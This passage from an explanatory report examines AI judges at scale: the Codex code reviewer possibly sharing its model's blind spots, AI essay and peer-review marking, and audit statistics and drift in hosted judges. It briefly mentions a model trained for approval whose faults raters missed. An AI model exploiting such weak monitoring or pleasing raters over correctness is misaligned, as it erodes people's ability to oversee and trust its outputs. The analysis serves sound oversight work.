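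The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests that Codex wrote entirely. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. These figures are only a rough guide to accuracy, because an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. They also don't measure faults in the 64% of Codex's pull requests that received no comment. Trębacz and colleagues do not report how many of those pull requests people check afterwards.

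OpenAI deliberately made the reviewer miss some faults in order to raise fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. The aim was to make only comments with a high value of:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to five minutes of lost time. A comment is worth making if it has at least a 23% chance of being correct. If a correct comment saves a hundred hours instead, the threshold falls to about 0.25%.

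Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model trained for different tasks, so they may overlook the same faults. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer was about as effective on Codex's code as on people's, but when they reduced its computation, its ability to find faults fell more on Codex's code. This test used only faults that people had already confirmed, so it could not detect any that both people and the model had missed.

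### Conference reviews and school essays

AI judges also assess human work in large numbers. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence provided AI reviews of submitted papers alongside human ones. In a survey described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. But 49.4% thought the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. Authors split almost evenly on whether it had raised important points that the human reviewers had missed, with 34.4% agreeing and 37.6% disagreeing. The survey collected opinions about usefulness and did not measure how often the reviews were right.

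No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, has used AI judges on about 500,000 pieces of writing since 2025. Judges compare two pieces at a time. The company recommends that AI make 90% of the comparisons and people make the other 10%, which is enough for people to see every piece twice. Most operators of automated systems could afford far less human checking.

After a year of this, Christodoulou and Wheadon, the company's director of education and its chief executive, report in *The black box of AI assessment* that the AI judges agree with people on 82–83% of comparisons, while two people agree on about 85%. If errors are independent, a person is right about 92% of the time and the AI about 89%. They also found that AI judges agree with each other more than people do. This makes the scores more repeatable, but the AI judges would also agree more if they all favoured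 the same irrelevant feature.

Some of the evidence does not depend on agreement with individual human verdicts. When the company split schools between AI and human judges, pupils' results in one session predicted their results in the next about equally well in both groups. The AI scores also rose with age as earlier research would predict, quickly at first and then more slowly. But a judge that mostly rewarded length could produce some of the same pattern, since older children tend to write more.

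No More Marking says that most large disagreements come from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. Its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* attributes every very large disagreement in nearly 200,000 pieces to human error, though this is the company's interpretation of its own data. Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge that the AI struggles with unusual writing and that teaching may change once schools know what it rewards. They have not found a way to trick it into giving an undeserved top mark, but they have yet to run systematic attacks.

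No More Marking estimates that the human part of the process takes a teacher six minutes for a class of 30 essays, compared with two hours using a rubric. If people see each essay twice, the teacher makes 30 comparisons, which leaves about 12 seconds for each. That may be enough time to notice an obvious mistake, but it is hardly enough to compare two essays of similar quality.

Two human comparisons also provide little evidence about a single essay. If people disagree with the AI on 17.5% of comparisons, and these disagreements are independent, they will disagree both times on about 3% of essays, or about 15,000 out of 500,000. Many of these will be close calls rather than AI errors. Across thousands of essays, however, the same comparisons would quickly reveal a general shift in what the AI rewards.

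AI markers have done less well on university essays. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that three leading systems, tested on over 750 essays, matched the human markers' degree class only about half the time. They were often wrong about the best and worst essays. Matching one of several degree classes is harder than choosing the better of two essays, so this result does not contradict the company's figures. But an average agreement rate can hide poor marking at the extremes, where a mark may matter most to the student.

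### What volume does to a fixed error rate

A judge's errors partly cancel out when it compares the average quality of two systems, but not when the aim is to find individual bad outputs.

Suppose a judge screens a billion outputs for a serious fault that occurs in one of every 10,000. It catches 95% of the faulty outputs (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Bad outputs | Good outputs |
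|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Passed | 5,000 | 989,901,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 999,900,000 |

The judge is correct about 99% of the time, but fewer than 1% of its 10.1 million flags are correct. At a minute per flag, checking them all would take about 168,000 hours, or 84 people working for a year. The judge also misses 5,000 bad outputs.

The share of flags that are correct is:

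precision = recall × b / (recall × b + false alarm rate × (1 − b))

where b is the share of outputs that are bad. For rare faults, precision depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Halving both of the judge's error rates raises precision only to 1.9%. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a hundredth of its original level. Even the original 1% is optimistic for many tasks, since the judge in *MKA* disagreed with human raters on 3.8% of clear pass-or-fail criteria.

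A larger judge could reduce the false alarm rate, but growth in the number of outputs offsets the gain. Google's token count for outside developers more than quadrupled in a year. If the number of outputs grew as fast, a judge's false alarm rate would have to fall to less than a quarter of its previous level to keep the number of false alarms constant.

A second judge could check the flags. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first judge's, only about 100,000 false alarms would remain, and nearly half the remaining flags would be correct. But if it repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, five million would remain and fewer than 2% of the remaining flags would be correct. Judges share many errors, and in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests the judge models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors.

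### What human audits can establish

People can still measure a judge's average accuracy at any volume, because the margin of error depends on the size of the sample they check:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the judge is right on 90% of verdicts, a random sample of 3,500 verdicts estimates its accuracy with a margin of error of about one percentage point. The same sample size is enough whether the judge has produced a hundred thousand verdicts or a hundred billion. However, people must be able to judge the sampled verdicts correctly, and the result applies only to the kinds of output sampled.

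Ruling out a rare failure takes a much larger sample. If a failure occurs with probability p, the chance of finding none in n random outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, an auditor needs to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 300,000

This is known as the "rule of three", because n is close to 3/p. At the Rwandan physicians' price, the audit would cost $2.75 million. The calculation also assumes that people recognise every failure they see, but Wen and colleagues' raters often missed faults in answers from a model trained for approval. If people recognise only 60% of failures, they need to check 500,000 outputs.

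Even a judge that meets the target will often fail this audit. In the screening example, the judge missed 5,000 bad outputs among the roughly 990 million it passed, or about 1 in 198,000. A sample of 300,000 passed outputs would contain about 1.5 bad ones on average and would have only a 22% chance of containing none. An auditor who found one bad output would need to expand the sample to about 474,000, and find no others, to support the same bound.

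Checking flags takes much less work than checking passed outputs. If people examine 1,000 random flags and find that only nine are correct, they know that most flags are false alarms. To learn about the failures the judge missed, they need to check a large sample of the outputs it passed. Using a second judge for this would save labour, but any failures that both judges miss would remain undetected.

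### Hosted judges that change without notice

An audit covers only the version of the judge that people checked, and the provider of a hosted judge may since have replaced that version under the same name. Rao and Callison-Burch used undated names for most of their models, and warn that later requests under those names could return different verdicts. Some of their comparisons between settings also use runs made eight days apart, so a change to the model in that time could account for part of the difference.

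The provider can also change how it runs the model. Rao and Callison-Burch reached DeepSeek's fast judge through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies. The mix of companies differed between two runs, and the bill rose from 1.34 to 1.70 times DeepSeek's list price. A provider can also change how much a judge reasons by default, which affects its accuracy and cost.

When the researchers ran OpenAI's fast judge twice on 82 items, it gave the same verdict on only 71. A user who sees a few verdicts change on a rerun therefore can't tell whether the model has changed or its output is varying randomly.

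A fixed set of control items can help detect when an update raises a judge's false alarm rate. Suppose a company regularly sends its judge the same 1,000 outputs that it knows to be good. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the judge will flag about ten each time. If an update doubles the rate, the judge will flag about 20, which is more than chance would normally produce. On a billion good outputs, the same update would add ten million false alarms.

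Monitoring whether the judge still catches rare failures is harder. If one output in 10,000 is bad, people would have to read about ten million random outputs to collect 1,000 bad ones. They could also find 1,000 by checking about 106,000 outputs that the judge flagged, but these would only include failures the judge can already catch. Its recall on this control set would start near 100%, regardless of its recall in deployment. Planting failures in good outputs avoids this problem, though planted failures may be easier to detect than real ones.

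Some providers offer dated model versions that they promise not to alter, usually for a limited time. A company can also keep its own copy of an open model, such as the Decider. Rao and Callison-Burch got identical verdicts and probabilities from the Decider in two runs a few minutes apart through Perplexity's service, but they did not test whether the results would be the same days later.
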